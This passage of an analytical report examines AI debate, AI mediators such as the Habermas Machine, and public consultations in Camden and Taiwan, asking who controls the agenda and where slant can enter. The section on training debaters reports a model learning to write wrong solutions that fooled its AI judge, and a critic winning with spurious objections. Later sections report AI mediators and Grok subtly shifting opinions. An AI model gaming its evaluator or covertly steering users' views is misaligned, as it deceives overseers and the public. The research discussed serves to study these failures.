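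So if a company told its debaters that a panel consisted mostly of car owners, both might prefer to argue against the charge. Assigning the sides guarantees that someone argues each case, but not that both are argued equally well. The models in the 2025 study were more persuasive when they argued for the answers they had given as their own (though another AI model, comparing arguments in pairs, gave better ratings to those that went against the debater's own answer). Two copies of one model may therefore be unevenly matched if that model leans towards congestion charges. Carro and colleagues measured the models' leanings before the debates, and a city could ask its supplier to do the same and publish the answers.

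The researchers in the 2026 experiment held each debater to one line of reasoning because they worried that models trained to be truthful would drift towards a shared position and differ only in wording. The rule made the contest clearer. On a public question, though, residents might want to hear about the agreement that such a rule prevents.

### What the judges can read

Early experiments gave the debaters a long text that the judge couldn't see and asked questions about it. This let the debaters know more than the judge without needing an AI system smarter than people. The results from 2022 to 2024 show how much the outcome of a debate depends on who holds the evidence, but they are now mainly of historical interest because the AI debaters were several generations older than today's.

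In 2022, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, debates of one or two turns between people did not make judges significantly more accurate. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when skilled people debated, but not when GPT-4 did. They also found that in consultancies between people, many of the judges' errors happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

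Akbir Khan and colleagues had better results with AI debaters in 2024. Their human judges reached up to 88% accuracy on difficult reading questions, according to Rahman and colleagues, and making the debaters more persuasive made the verdicts more accurate. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. When the judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate was no longer consistently better than having the judges answer directly.

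The human judges in the 2026 experiment benefited from debate even though the debaters had no text that the judges couldn't see. Still, a language model usually has more information about fusion reactors or exoplanets than someone recruited online. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it must change a belief the judge already holds.

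This gives a designer an incentive to choose residents who know little about the traffic forecast, because they can learn more from a debate and the organisers can then report a larger improvement. But residents who haven't read the forecast depend on whatever the debaters choose to quote. A fair test would compare the debate with giving people the forecast and time to read it.

The detective stories show some of what judges can miss. In one, a necklace disappears during a party. The real clue is a set of heel marks in the carpet, but one suspect also has a suit with large pockets. Of the 34 judges who explained their decision by physical evidence, 29 named the culprit, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. The judges had only six speeches about the story, which both debaters had in full. People who reason well may be more likely to pick out physical evidence, so drawing attention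 to it wouldn't necessarily help the others.

### Training the debaters

None of the debaters in the experiments by Carro's, Rahman's and Liu's teams had been trained on the verdicts of their human judges. A company that trained debaters on such verdicts would soon have debaters that differed from those in the experiments. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* provides evidence about what might happen, though only with an AI judge and mathematical problems.

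The researchers trained one model in two roles. As the solver, it wrote a solution to a problem, and as the critic, it argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model judged whether the solver's answer was correct, and whichever role convinced the judge received the reward. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy with no critic, so the judge saw only the solution.

Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. A copy trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, but the accuracy also lasted, which matters when nobody has the correct answers, because a company then can't tell when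 training has started to do harm.

The result depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, though the researchers concede that it also prevents a critic from fully explaining a complicated objection. A city that limited its debaters to 150 words would face the same trade-off. The claim that "the charge will cut traffic" fits easily, but a careful explanation of why the forecast is unreliable may not, so the limit could favour the side with the simpler case.

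A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026 went less well. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that their solver became more accurate, but their critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Their problems were easier than those in the first experiment, and their model could already solve most of them. The researchers behind the first experiment think this led Wells and colleagues to limit how long the model could reason. The comparison doesn't show whether either difference caused the spurious objections. If either did, fairly technical choices could determine whether training makes a debater better at checking its opponent or better at manipulating the judge. Residents told only that their debaters had "trained through debate" couldn't tell which had happened.

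More persuasive debaters can help judges, but only if persuasiveness favours the truth. In Khan's experiments, they made judges more accurate, presumably because the side with the truth could make better use of the extra skill. Debaters in the COVID-19 debates relied mostly on conflicting evidence and seldom on emotional appeals or stories. In the detective experiment, however, a persuasive style helped whichever side had it, and on a question of value, there may be no truth for persuasiveness to favour.

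### Counting a jury's votes

Most debate experiments use one judge at a time, but a city would use a panel. To study panels, Carro and colleagues took people who had each read the same debate alone and later sorted them into 72 groups of three. They counted each group's votes once by simple majority and once weighted by each judge's stated confidence.

| Counting rule | Groups right before the debate | Groups right after it |
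|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gain of almost 20 points in each row came from reading the debate, since the counting rule was the same before and after. The choice of counting rule changed the number of correct groups by only two, 47 against 45. Grouping people didn't add much either. In an overlapping pool of individual judges, 61.3% were right after the debate. If three such judges erred independently, their majority would be right about 67% of the time, slightly more often than the groups were.

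Weighting by confidence is risky. In that pool, judgments with a confidence of 85 or more were right 75% of the time, so giving them more weight made sense. In the detective experiment, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. A city wouldn't know in advance whether confident residents were more likely to be right about its question. The rule also departs from the equal treatment of voters that May's theorem requires, and any resident who learned about it could gain influence by claiming to be 100% sure.

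Discussion among the judges didn't make them more accurate. In another version of the 2026 experiment, people read a debate and then talked it over online in small groups for three to ten minutes. Accuracy was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% after, but their confidence rose from 66 to 71. The discussions were short, and the participants were strangers with no stake in the answer, so a weekend assembly might do better.

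Carro and colleagues found that discussion can make panels of AI judges less accurate. When three copies of the same model had to reach a consensus, the share of correct group answers fell from 49% to 44%. Most of the loss came from panels in which the researchers had given two of the three judges the correct general belief. Accuracy on those panels fell from 93% to 82%, so discussion sometimes turned a correct majority into a wrong consensus. Panels of seven that mixed models and personalities improved from 58% to 64%, but the researchers changed both together, so they can't say which helped.

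Organisers could also replace the whole jury with AI judges. Rahman and colleagues gave an AI model the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of each of their human judges and had it assess the same kind of debates. The AI judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people. But when both judged the same debate, they agreed only 66% of the time. That might be acceptable for checking claims about masks, but a council that used such judges to decide on a charge would publish a verdict that many of the people they imitated would reject.

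### What an answer key can and can't measure

Someone could calculate that 57.6% of judges were right only because they already knew which statement was true. Experimenters therefore need questions that have a settled answer and a plausible wrong one, and judges who don't already know which is which. Carro and colleagues point out that these requirements conflict with studying strong opinions, since politically divisive subjects often have no agreed answer. The COVID-19 claims were a rare compromise between the two aims.

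When a question has no known correct answer, researchers can count how many people change their minds, but they can't say whether the change was an improvement. The 2025 study of moral dilemmas therefore measured how often each debater won and didn't report accuracy. If reading a debate moved ten residents from opposing a charge to supporting it, they might have learned something, fallen for a style of argument, or been led to think more about asthma than about the cost.

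A city could use an answer key for part of its decision. "Would a £5 charge reduce traffic in the centre by at least 10% in its first year?" will have an answer once the year is over, and the council could record how well its debates predicted such outcomes. That record would be a useful check on the company that supplied the debaters, but it wouldn't show whether the same debaters were fair on whether a 10% reduction is worth £5 a day. A slanted debate on that question would win extra votes for one side without producing errors that anyone could count.

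An answer key also requires someone to set the question before the experiment starts. Researchers set the questions for the judges in both studies led by Carro, the judges in the COVID-19 and detective experiments, and the AI judge in the training experiment. None of these judges could choose a different question or reword the one they had. Rahman's judges had the most freedom because they could ask the debaters anything, but they still had to mark a given claim true or false. These experiments vary almost everything in a debate except who sets the question, so they provide no direct evidence about the choice that gave the designers of the flying club's agenda their power.

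Organisers can test for a designer's influence without an answer key by randomly giving people different versions of the same debate and comparing their verdicts. A panel of 100 is too small for this test. With 50 residents reading each version, chance alone would often produce a gap of ten points, which is more than the average effect of style in the detective experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 points, organisers would need about 530 people for each version. That is affordable online, where each judge in the detective experiment cost less than five dollars, so a council could test several versions before its panel met.

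The same method would work for the question. Researchers could let half the panels amend the question before reading a debate, then ask all the panels to vote on the original wording as well. If the panels that amended the question voted differently on the original, or mostly chose an option it left out, the researchers would have measured part of the designer's power over the agenda.

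## Experiments on AI mediators that write group statements

Participants in AI mediation have more influence than a debate's judges, because the system writes its statements from their opinions. But participants can rank only the statements the system shows them.

### From 175 questions to one statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the Habermas Machine with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. The researchers wrote 175 questions, which a language model used as examples to write 10,000 more. They kept about 5,500 after checking them for safety, ethics, clarity and the potential to stimulate varied discussion. Each group, usually of five people, worked through three questions in about an hour. Participants couldn't add or replace questions.

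For each question, participants had five minutes to write 10 to 200 words in private, and they wrote 65 on average. They never talked to each other or read each other's opinions, so they learned about the rest of the group only from the system's statements. This gives the system's designers far more influence than the chair of an ordinary meeting has.

The system then wrote 16 drafts of a group statement using Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model that had been further trained on statements earlier participants rated highly. In their 2026 article about the system, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that it checked for exact duplicates but had no other special mechanism to make the drafts varied or representative. If all 16 drafts support a congestion charge and differ only in the exemptions, a resident who wants road closures has no draft proposing them to vote for.

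Nobody read the drafts at this stage. A smaller model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicted how each member of the group would rank them. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the system infers people's preferences at this step instead of asking for them. The system combined the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, which compares options in pairs and picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. The method also stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, but those drafts still take up places. If 15 of the 16 drafts are much the same, only one place is left for anything else.

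The system repeated this election to get several winners, which participants then ranked themselves. Their rankings could correct a bad prediction about the winners, but participants couldn't choose a good draft that had lost, because they never saw it. After the critiques, the system produced revised statements in the same way. The procedure always returned either the original winner or the best revision, even if participants gave both a low rating.

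The researchers also tested versions of the system without some of its components, a method called ablation. According to the 2026 article, the simulated election did most to produce statements that people endorsed. Its prediction model and counting rule are therefore good places to look for a slant. However, the ablation measured how much people liked the statements, so it can't show which component could do most to favour one side.

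### Four people at nine or five people at six

Suppose five residents would each give three statements about a congestion charge a score out of 10. X says the city should introduce the charge, Y says it should try the charge for six months, and Z says it should introduce the charge but exempt night workers. One of the residents is a nurse who drives home at 4 a.m.

| Statement | The other four | The nurse | Total | Lowest score |
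|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 each | 1 | 37 | 1 |
| Y | 6 each | 6 | 30 | 6 |
| Z | 8 each | 8 | 40 | 8 |

If the system drafts only X and Y, X wins under a rule that adds up the scores, and Y wins under a rule that considers only the worst-off person. A designer can also mix the two rules. If the lowest score gets a weight of w and the average score a weight of 1 − w, then:

X scores 7.4(1 − w) + w, and Y scores 6

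Y wins once w exceeds about 0.22, so raising w from 0.2 to 0.25 would change the group's statement even if no resident changed their opinion. Z would win under all of these rules, but only if the model generated it.

DeepMind researchers tried rules from both ends of this range in a 2022 predecessor of the Habermas Machine. The 2026 article gives two reasons for preferring rankings to scores. Scoring relies on the assumption that one person's strength of feeling is comparable with another's, and it may reward people who exaggerate. Under the worst-off rule, for example, a resident who prefers X could give Y a score of 0, and X would win because its lowest score is 1. With rankings, this kind of exaggeration has no effect, but the nurse's strong objection to X counts the same as a mild one. Four of the five residents rank X above Y, so X wins, and the nurse's main protection is the chance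 to write a critique.

### What people agreed to

In the 2024 experiments, Tessler and colleagues estimated how much critiques help a minority. They converted each opinion and statement into numbers that represent its meaning, then placed it on a line between "agree" and "disagree". On average, 29% of a group was in the minority. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to the minority's size, and 0.36 in the revised ones. The researchers suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, which prompts the minority to object. The weight of 0.36 resulted from a procedure with one round of critiques, not from a deliberate choice, and a different number of rounds might have produced a different weight.

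Participants' own opinions moved the other way, more often toward the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, depending on the experiment, and the minority grew in 20 to 26%. A minority can therefore gain influence over the group statement's wording while losing supporters.

Groups preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. In each of the 75 groups, the researchers picked one member at random to mediate, trained them and paid them a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. The machine's margin over these amateurs was modest, and the comparison left out the critiques. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to express the writer's own opinion, but they saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

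Groups also became less divided. Agreement, measured as the gap between the shares of members on each side of an issue, rose by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not rise among 372 other people who read each other's opinions without a mediator, so something about the mediation, beyond learning what others thought, brought people together. This helps a council that wants agreement, but it also means that whoever writes the statement has influence over opinion. Human mediators may have the same influence, since the researchers found similar convergence when the human's statement won.

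The direction of these changes was clearer in a virtual citizens' assembly. Two hundred people, chosen to be representative of the UK population, considered the same nine questions in small groups over three weekly sessions, without expert testimony. Their opinions shifted in a consistent direction on five of the questions.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
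| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

Two of these shifts turned a minority into a majority. They might reflect good arguments that many groups found independently, or a slant in the model that wrote every group's statements. The researchers checked for a slant by testing whether groups moved further towards "agree" when more of their statements leaned that way. They found no significant relationship (coefficient 0.11, standard error 0.07) and concluded that bias in the model didn't explain the shifts.

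That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.25, so the data are compatible with no effect and with a moderate one. The test also depends on differences between groups, so it could easily miss a slant that affected them all equally. And it measures only how far each statement supports or opposes a position, so it can't detect which reasons the statement emphasised. A statement could sit exactly in the middle of the group's opinions on asylum and still mention only the economic arguments.

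### The values in the design

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the researchers' choice of questions conflicts with political scientist Robert Dahl's democratic criterion that the members of an association must control its agenda. The 175 original questions include whether horoscopes are good for people and whether to "further increase" taxes on corporations, and he notes that "further" can imply taxes have already gone up a lot. The researchers also removed questions that might provoke offensive comments, but did not publish a definition of "offensive". Removing such questions may be sensible in an experiment, but a public body that did the same could keep a legitimate grievance off the agenda.

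Palomo Hernández concedes that writing the questions isn't strictly part of the machine, which could just as well take them from participants. His more basic objection is that participants write opinions and rate statements alone, so they never have to defend a view to someone who disagrees, and that the system takes their preferences as input instead of as something they might work out by arguing. The nurse, for example, can object to a statement, but she can't ask the other four why they think night workers should pay.

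He also argues that the machine is based on a misreading of Habermas, for whom people in a discussion should be open to agreement but need not reach it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a similar argument by Volpe, that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in deliberation. The designers can answer in part that a statement can say the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* adds that a different prompt could make the machine highlight disagreement. But this supports the wider claim that the goal is a choice, which the designers made in the experiments.

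Palomo Hernández is less convincing when he calls the standard of fairness in the Habermas Machine utilitarian. He bases this on its 2022 predecessor, which added up scores, whereas the Habermas Machine counts rankings. But participants had no say in the rule used by either system.

In 2026 the designers proposed several remedies, each of which leaves someone with a further choice to make.

| Problem | Remedy that Tessler and colleagues suggest | Choice that remains |
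|---|---|---|
| The drafts may omit some opinions | Generate drafts that reflect minority and majority opinions in proportion | How to measure the range of opinion |
| Predictions may be worse for some people | Train on more varied people, let participants see and correct their predicted rankings, and ask questions when the model is unsure | Which predictions to show, and when to ask |
| Errors in predictions may distort the result | Use counting methods that allow for uncertainty | Which method to use |
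| Nobody can check a statement based on 1,000 opinions | Combine opinions in stages, so that people can inspect each stage | Who goes in which group |

People over 65 were underrepresented in the training data, and Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may be less accurate for people who don't naturally write in standard English. Letting participants correct their predicted rankings would transfer real power to them, because they could then see the simulated election that currently takes place without them.

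The remedy for large groups needs more caution. In the designers' example, 1,000 residents sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine finds common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. If each stage followed its majority, a view could win with the support of only 216 residents, six at each of six tables in each of six clusters. The Habermas Machine doesn't simply follow majorities, and random seating would make this arrangement extremely unlikely, but whoever assigns the seats could greatly influence the result.

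The designers leave open who should train and run such a system, how to keep it secure and protect people's privacy, and whether participants would still be sincere when a decision had real political stakes. They suggest that other online tools for large groups could help the public choose the questions on a later assembly's agenda.

### Guarantees for a slate of statements

One way to protect the nurse is to publish several statements instead of one. In 2023, Sara Fish and colleagues proposed a method for this called generative social choice. *Habermolt* describes it as guaranteeing that a set of statements represents people's opinions proportionally.

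The central guarantee is called balanced justified representation. Suppose n people have a slate of k statements, and the procedure assigns about n/k people to each statement. Let uᵢ(α) be how much person i likes statement α, and let ω(i) be the statement assigned to person i. The slate fails if there is a group S of at least n/k people, a statement α and a threshold θ such that:

uᵢ(α) ≥ θ and uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ, for every person i in S

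With 100 residents and five statements, any 20 residents are enough to form such a group. If 20 night workers would all rate an exemption at least 8 out of 10, the slate must give at least one of them a statement they rate 8 or higher. α can be any possible statement, including one that nobody has drafted. In principle, this solves the problem of the missing statement Z, but it assumes that a language model can write the best statement for a given set of people and predict how much each person would like it. The guarantee is weaker if the model does either task imperfectly.

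Nineteen night workers would have no guarantee, and 20 would be guaranteed only that at least one of them gets a statement they like well enough. The designer sets this minimum group size by choosing how many statements the slate contains. Ten statements would lower it to ten residents, while a single statement would raise it to all 100. For the five residents scoring X, Y and Z, a slate containing only X passes the test despite the nurse's score of 1, unless all five would score some other statement above 9.

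The guarantee also doesn't cover how the question is chosen or what happens to the slate. A council could publish five statements that represent its residents fairly and then act only on the one it liked best.

### Delegates and models that choose the question

*Habermolt* spreads drafting among many AI agents instead of leaving it to a single central model, which should help with the problem of unrepresentative drafts. Each agent interviews its user, writes opinions on the user's behalf and ranks the available statements. It can also add its own statement if an important position appears to be missing.

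The agents' opinions may have been less varied than their users' own. The researchers measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. The average similarity was 0.745 when agents wrote opinions from memory, compared with 0.649 when they first interviewed their users about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar (0.747). The comparison includes only 33 opinions based on topic interviews, and similar opinions can still be accurate. But if agents repeat the same phrases and ideas when they know little about their users, a deliberation with 54 agents may include far fewer than 54 points of view.

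A council could go further and let AI agents choose the question. Hong and Yoon (2026) tried this in *When Models Choose the Question*, using 576 forums made up entirely of AI agents. The agents read a chapter of a philosophical novel for children, proposed questions, discussed and rewrote them, and voted for one. They then wrote conclusions and voted on those. Most agents had instructions to hold an exaggerated value, such as too much or too little of some virtue, but one agent in each forum had no such instructions.

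Discussion made the questions narrower. The share offering two explicit alternatives rose by 45 percentage points between the first proposals and the rewritten versions, and 69% of the questions that won the vote had this form. The opposed values may have encouraged this, so people might behave differently. Still, a question like "Should the city charge drivers or leave things as they are?" hides support for road closures because it doesn't offer them as an option.

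The agents also concentrated on passages where the book already named a philosophical issue. If a council gave its agents a briefing booklet and let them choose the question, whoever wrote the booklet might effectively set the agenda. The agents without assigned values wrote 17% of the winning questions but 46% of the winning conclusions, so an apparently neutral participant can have a large say in the final statement even if others decide what it is about.

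### Whether people would notice a slanted mediator

No published experiment seems to have given groups a deliberately slanted AI mediator and then asked whether they noticed. The closest is *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), in which 879 people, in groups of three, discussed how to divide real money among charities. Each discussion lasted five minutes, and many included an AI facilitator. Participants stated their preferred split before and after the discussion.

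The facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but they shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Nobody had told them to favour a charity. Participants preferred having a facilitator, and they reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where facilitators influenced the result. They also said the facilitators made discussions more inclusive, although participation did not become more equal. Parisi and colleagues looked for the shifts in an exploratory analysis, and with nine charities and several kinds of facilitator, the largest shift probably overstates the typical one. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat participants' satisfaction as evidence that a mediator is neutral.

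Other facilitators have had little effect on decisions. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event, with relevant facts spread among their members. An AI facilitator got people to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly changed the final choice. In *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), 24 groups of three senior members and one junior member sided with the seniors in 80% of decisions. Neither AI-generated counterarguments nor an AI that passed on the junior member's views changed this. People in both studies could talk to each other, whereas the Habermas Machine's participants depended on the AI to learn what the others thought, so its influence could be greater.

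A mediator may also slant a text without anyone intending it. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to improve social media posts while preserving their meaning. The models still tended to shift the opinions in particular directions, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. The researchers then modelled what happens when people repeatedly read opinions that an AI system has altered. Let x be an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour), and let ν be the opinion that the system treats as neutral. The system turns x into:

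mx + (1 − m)ν

The closer m is to 1, the less it changes. In each round, people give a weight of λ to their original opinion x₀ and a weight of 1 − λ to the altered opinions they read. If everyone starts with the same opinion, they eventually settle at:

x* = [λx₀ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)ν] / [1 − (1 − λ)m]

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, the system's neutral point is 0.7, m is 0.9 and λ is 0.2. A single rewrite moves an opinion from 0.5 to 0.52, which few readers would notice. In the long run, opinion settles at about 0.557, a shift almost three times as large. The Habermas Machine had only one round of revision, so this long-run shift would matter more for a mediator that works with the same people for months.

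Tsirtsis and colleagues also studied a feature of the social network X in which Grok, an AI model, explains posts. On abortion, Grok supplied supporting context more often for pro-life posts than for pro-choice ones, and the researchers traced this slant to a specific design decision, one guideline in Grok's instructions. A user who saw only the explanations would have had no obvious way to discover this.

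Researchers have varied the slant of AI summaries shown to individual readers. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people saw mock search results on public issues, some with an AI summary that emphasised either benefits or harms. Readers' attitudes moved towards the summary they saw. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) comes closer to measuring awareness of slant, since its participants reported how far AI had led the wording of their group's final description. But people can recognise that AI wrote most of a statement without realising that the AI favoured one side.

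A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could run three versions of the Habermas Machine: one that secretly favours drafts supporting a congestion charge, one that secretly favours drafts opposing it, and one that favours neither. Participants would record their opinions before and after, then say whether the statement favoured one side and, if so, which. The neutral version is essential because almost half the people who read an unaltered debate in the detective experiment also reported bias.

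The test would have to be large. Detecting a shift of 8.6 percentage points takes about 530 people per version if they respond independently, but members of the same group see the same statements. If their responses had a correlation of 0.2, a test with groups of five would need 530 × (1 + 4 × 0.2), or about 950 people in 190 groups, per version. Three versions would need about 570 groups, compared with 349 in the three main Habermas Machine experiments. The researchers could also show half the groups the drafts that lost the simulated election. If those groups were better at spotting the slant, any city that used a mediator could add this safeguard with little extra work, since the system has already written the drafts.

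## Public processes that have used AI deliberation tools

Between September 2025 and March 2026, the London Borough of Camden asked residents what they wanted from adult social care, which supports people who are ill, disabled or old. This was the first trial of Waves, a method that alternates between open online consultation and a small panel selected by lot. Demos, a British think tank, led the trial with funding from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Camden's final reports, from July 2026, are detailed enough to trace the agenda from the choice of topic to the cabinet's response, but the council wrote them, and no independent evaluation seems to have appeared.

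### Topic and question in Camden

Camden Council, not its residents, chose the topic. *We Care* (2026), a council paper for its cabinet, explains that the council picked social care because most people will need it, the system is under strain and a national commission was considering reform. In August 2025, the month before the public could take part, New Local, a think tank helping councils learn from the trial, wrote that Camden was already finalising its plans for a deliberation on care. The council had good reasons to consult people about care, but a resident who thought housing was more urgent had no way to say so.

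Camden Council also hoped to change opinions. One "marker of success", it said, was for more residents to speak up about the importance of social care and the need to fund it properly. By that standard, a panel that came to doubt the case for more funding would have been a disappointment. Councils often try to raise awareness, but it is awkward to do so in a process also meant to find out what residents think.

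A board of national experts and council staff reviewed the content. The cabinet member for social care chaired the board, and three board members also gave presentations to the panel. This arrangement probably made the information more accurate, but it left the board less independent than the advisory group in Cambridge.

According to Camden Council's official account, *Who Cares?* (2026), the process opened by asking residents what "would matter most" if they or someone they loved needed care. This wording helped people with no experience of care to answer. It also encouraged them to think as future users of the service, whereas asking which other services they would cut to pay for care would have made them think as taxpayers.

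More than 1,200 people answered over five weeks on Remesh, an online survey platform. After writing an answer, each person saw a random selection of other people's answers and agreed or disagreed with them. An algorithm used these responses to predict how people would vote on answers they hadn't seen, much as the Habermas Machine predicts rankings. The supplier didn't resolve Camden's technical questions about the predictions, so Camden ignored them. That was prudent, but it left council staff to decide what the answers had in common.

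### From 2,235 answers to 28 headings

The project team condensed the residents' contributions repeatedly as the process went on.

| Stage | What residents produced | What went forward |
|---|---|---|
| Open consultation | 2,235 priorities | Ten themes |
| Panel of 41 | 142 proposed actions | 71 actions |
| Second open consultation | 564 completed responses | Four questions for the panel |
| Panel of 30 | Expectations of five groups | 28 headings in the cabinet paper |

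Nearly 800 people in the first consultation said they were interested in doing more. A specialist organisation randomly selected 50 of them for the panel to reflect the borough's population. Of those selected, 41 took part and 30 returned for the final sessions.

The council wrote a short description of each of the ten themes. Its report on the findings, also called *We Care* (2026), includes these descriptions alongside quotations from the panel, some of which repeat them almost word for word. One description is that care "should reflect personal identity, culture and background". The report quotes a panel member saying the same thing and adding, "That sounds really like a good idea to me." The member was apparently reading the council's text aloud, yet the report presents the quotation as an insight from the discussion. The member may have agreed wholeheartedly, but agreeing with a sentence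 on a screen is weaker evidence of someone's priorities than coming up with it.

The panel ranked "choice and control" first and affordable care second. But when members proposed actions, they discussed the quality and safety of care and how to value the people who provide it, subjects closest to the themes ranked third and last. Camden Council doesn't explain who picked the subjects for discussion, or whether they did so before the ranking. Only one of the 71 actions, a change to the threshold above which people pay for all their own care, would clearly reduce what users pay. The panel discussed funding in the final phase, after the list of actions was complete.

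The action with the most votes, which was for the council to bring more care in-house, is missing from the final expectations. Under these, the council should check the quality of the organisations it commissions and involve residents in choosing them, which assumes that outside organisations will continue to provide care.

The vote may have been unreliable. It took place on PSi, a platform for audio discussions, where each member discussed only some of the 71 ideas in ten-minute rounds. Camden Council calls the ranking "premature". Members may also have changed their minds as they learned more, since later sessions "gently challenged" their ideas. Or the idea of in-house care may have been lost when the task changed from proposing actions to writing expectations, although members could still have written that they expected the council to employ more carers itself. A final vote on the idea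 would have shown whether the panel had rejected it or never returned to it.

The format did influence what else the panel produced. The panel was asked for its expectations of individuals, communities, care workers, the council and central government, because the council regarded care as a responsibility that all of them share. None of the panel's ten most popular actions was for individuals to look after their own health, but one of the final expectations is. Prevention had come up in the second consultation, so the idea didn't come only from the format, but the format required the panel to list some expectation of individuals.

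Members had some control over the vote, since they set the threshold for consensus at 73% support. All five sets of expectations passed, with between 83% and 97% support. The council reports one result for each set, so these figures don't show how many people would have rejected a particular item.

The reports also contain shorter versions of what the panel wrote. On funding, the panel wanted a law requiring the government to implement what an independent body says. The summary next to it doesn't mention a law, only that the government should "be guided by independence and meaningful public voice". The list of headings in the cabinet paper omits an expectation that the government should require fair pay for care workers, although raising their wages was the second most popular action. Councillors could find both omitted points in the appendix. Leaving out fair pay may have been an oversight.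 Camden Council doesn't say who wrote the summaries or whether the panel approved them.

### What the cabinet did with the result

When it launched the project, Camden Council (2025) promised thousands of residents "the chance to shape decisions about care and support". Ten months later, the cabinet paper presented the findings "for noting" and asked for no formal decision. The resolution, recorded in opengovernment.network's *We Care* (2026), was to note the findings, promote them to national politicians and others, and suggest a debate in the full council. A week later, another paper, also titled *We Care* (2026), asked the committee that scrutinises social care to note the findings too, and to consider which next steps it might want to revisit.

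The findings may still influence policy. The council plans to report back to participants in autumn 2026 and to use the findings in its next care strategy, which should reach the cabinet in 2027. But the council alone decides which expectations to adopt and whether it has met them. It has already concluded that it does most of what the 71 actions propose and needs to communicate this better. A resident who asked for more oversight of private care companies might conclude instead that the existing oversight isn't working.

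AI played little part in the Camden process. The council ignored Remesh's predictions and had to check PSi's automated analysis by hand. Few members used KnowMore, an AI system that answered questions from a fixed collection of documents, and the final sessions took place on Zoom. In Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, someone on the Demos team recalls that some groups without a human facilitator sat in silence at first, though 83 to 93% of members felt they had opportunities to share their ideas. Camden is therefore better evidence about the power of officials who condense what people say than about the power of software. If AI makes condensing cheaper, public bodies will probably do more of it.

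Demos selected the software, and Camden council had no say in which tools to test either. Weinberg (2026) warns in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that public bodies often lack the expertise to check such tools and give up or neglect their right to audit them. Camden at least noticed that it couldn't get the answers it needed from Remesh, and acted on it.

### Uber in Taiwan

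In 2015 Taiwan's government consulted the public about Uber, whose drivers were competing with licensed taxis. It used vTaiwan, a programme that civic technology volunteers ran with officials. A topic could go ahead only if a ministry agreed to take part, so the government could keep an issue off the programme.

The consultation used Polis, a tool for mapping opinion. Participants vote on short statements (agree, disagree or pass) and can add their own, but they can't reply to one another. The software groups people who vote alike and identifies statements that have support in every group. Organisers usually provide the opening statements and can remove unsuitable ones.

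Participants had more control over the agenda here than in Camden. The organisers brought the statements with very broad support to a public meeting with officials, Uber and taxi associations. Participants' own words therefore set much of its agenda, without anyone first turning them into themes.

A statement may attract broad support because it avoids the main disagreement. One of the most popular statements in the Uber consultation was that the government should use Uber's arrival to push taxi companies to improve their service. Uber's passengers and taxi drivers could both agree with that, whatever they thought about letting Uber's drivers work without a taxi licence. Other popular statements were more specific, and later rules addressed some of the same issues. But the government also imposed heavy fines, and Uber suspended its service in 2017 before returning with rental-car partners,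 so it is hard to tell how much of the eventual settlement came from the consultation.

The best-known criticism of vTaiwan came from Jason Hsu, who had helped to create it. By then an opposition legislator, he told *MIT Technology Review* in 2018 that it was "a tiger without teeth" because the government didn't have to act on the results. Participants also chose to take part, so support across every group of voters didn't necessarily mean support across Taiwan. Weinberg thinks tools like Polis can preserve minority views that would otherwise disappear, but he also warns that systems for ranking comments are never neutral.

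### Rules for a chatbot

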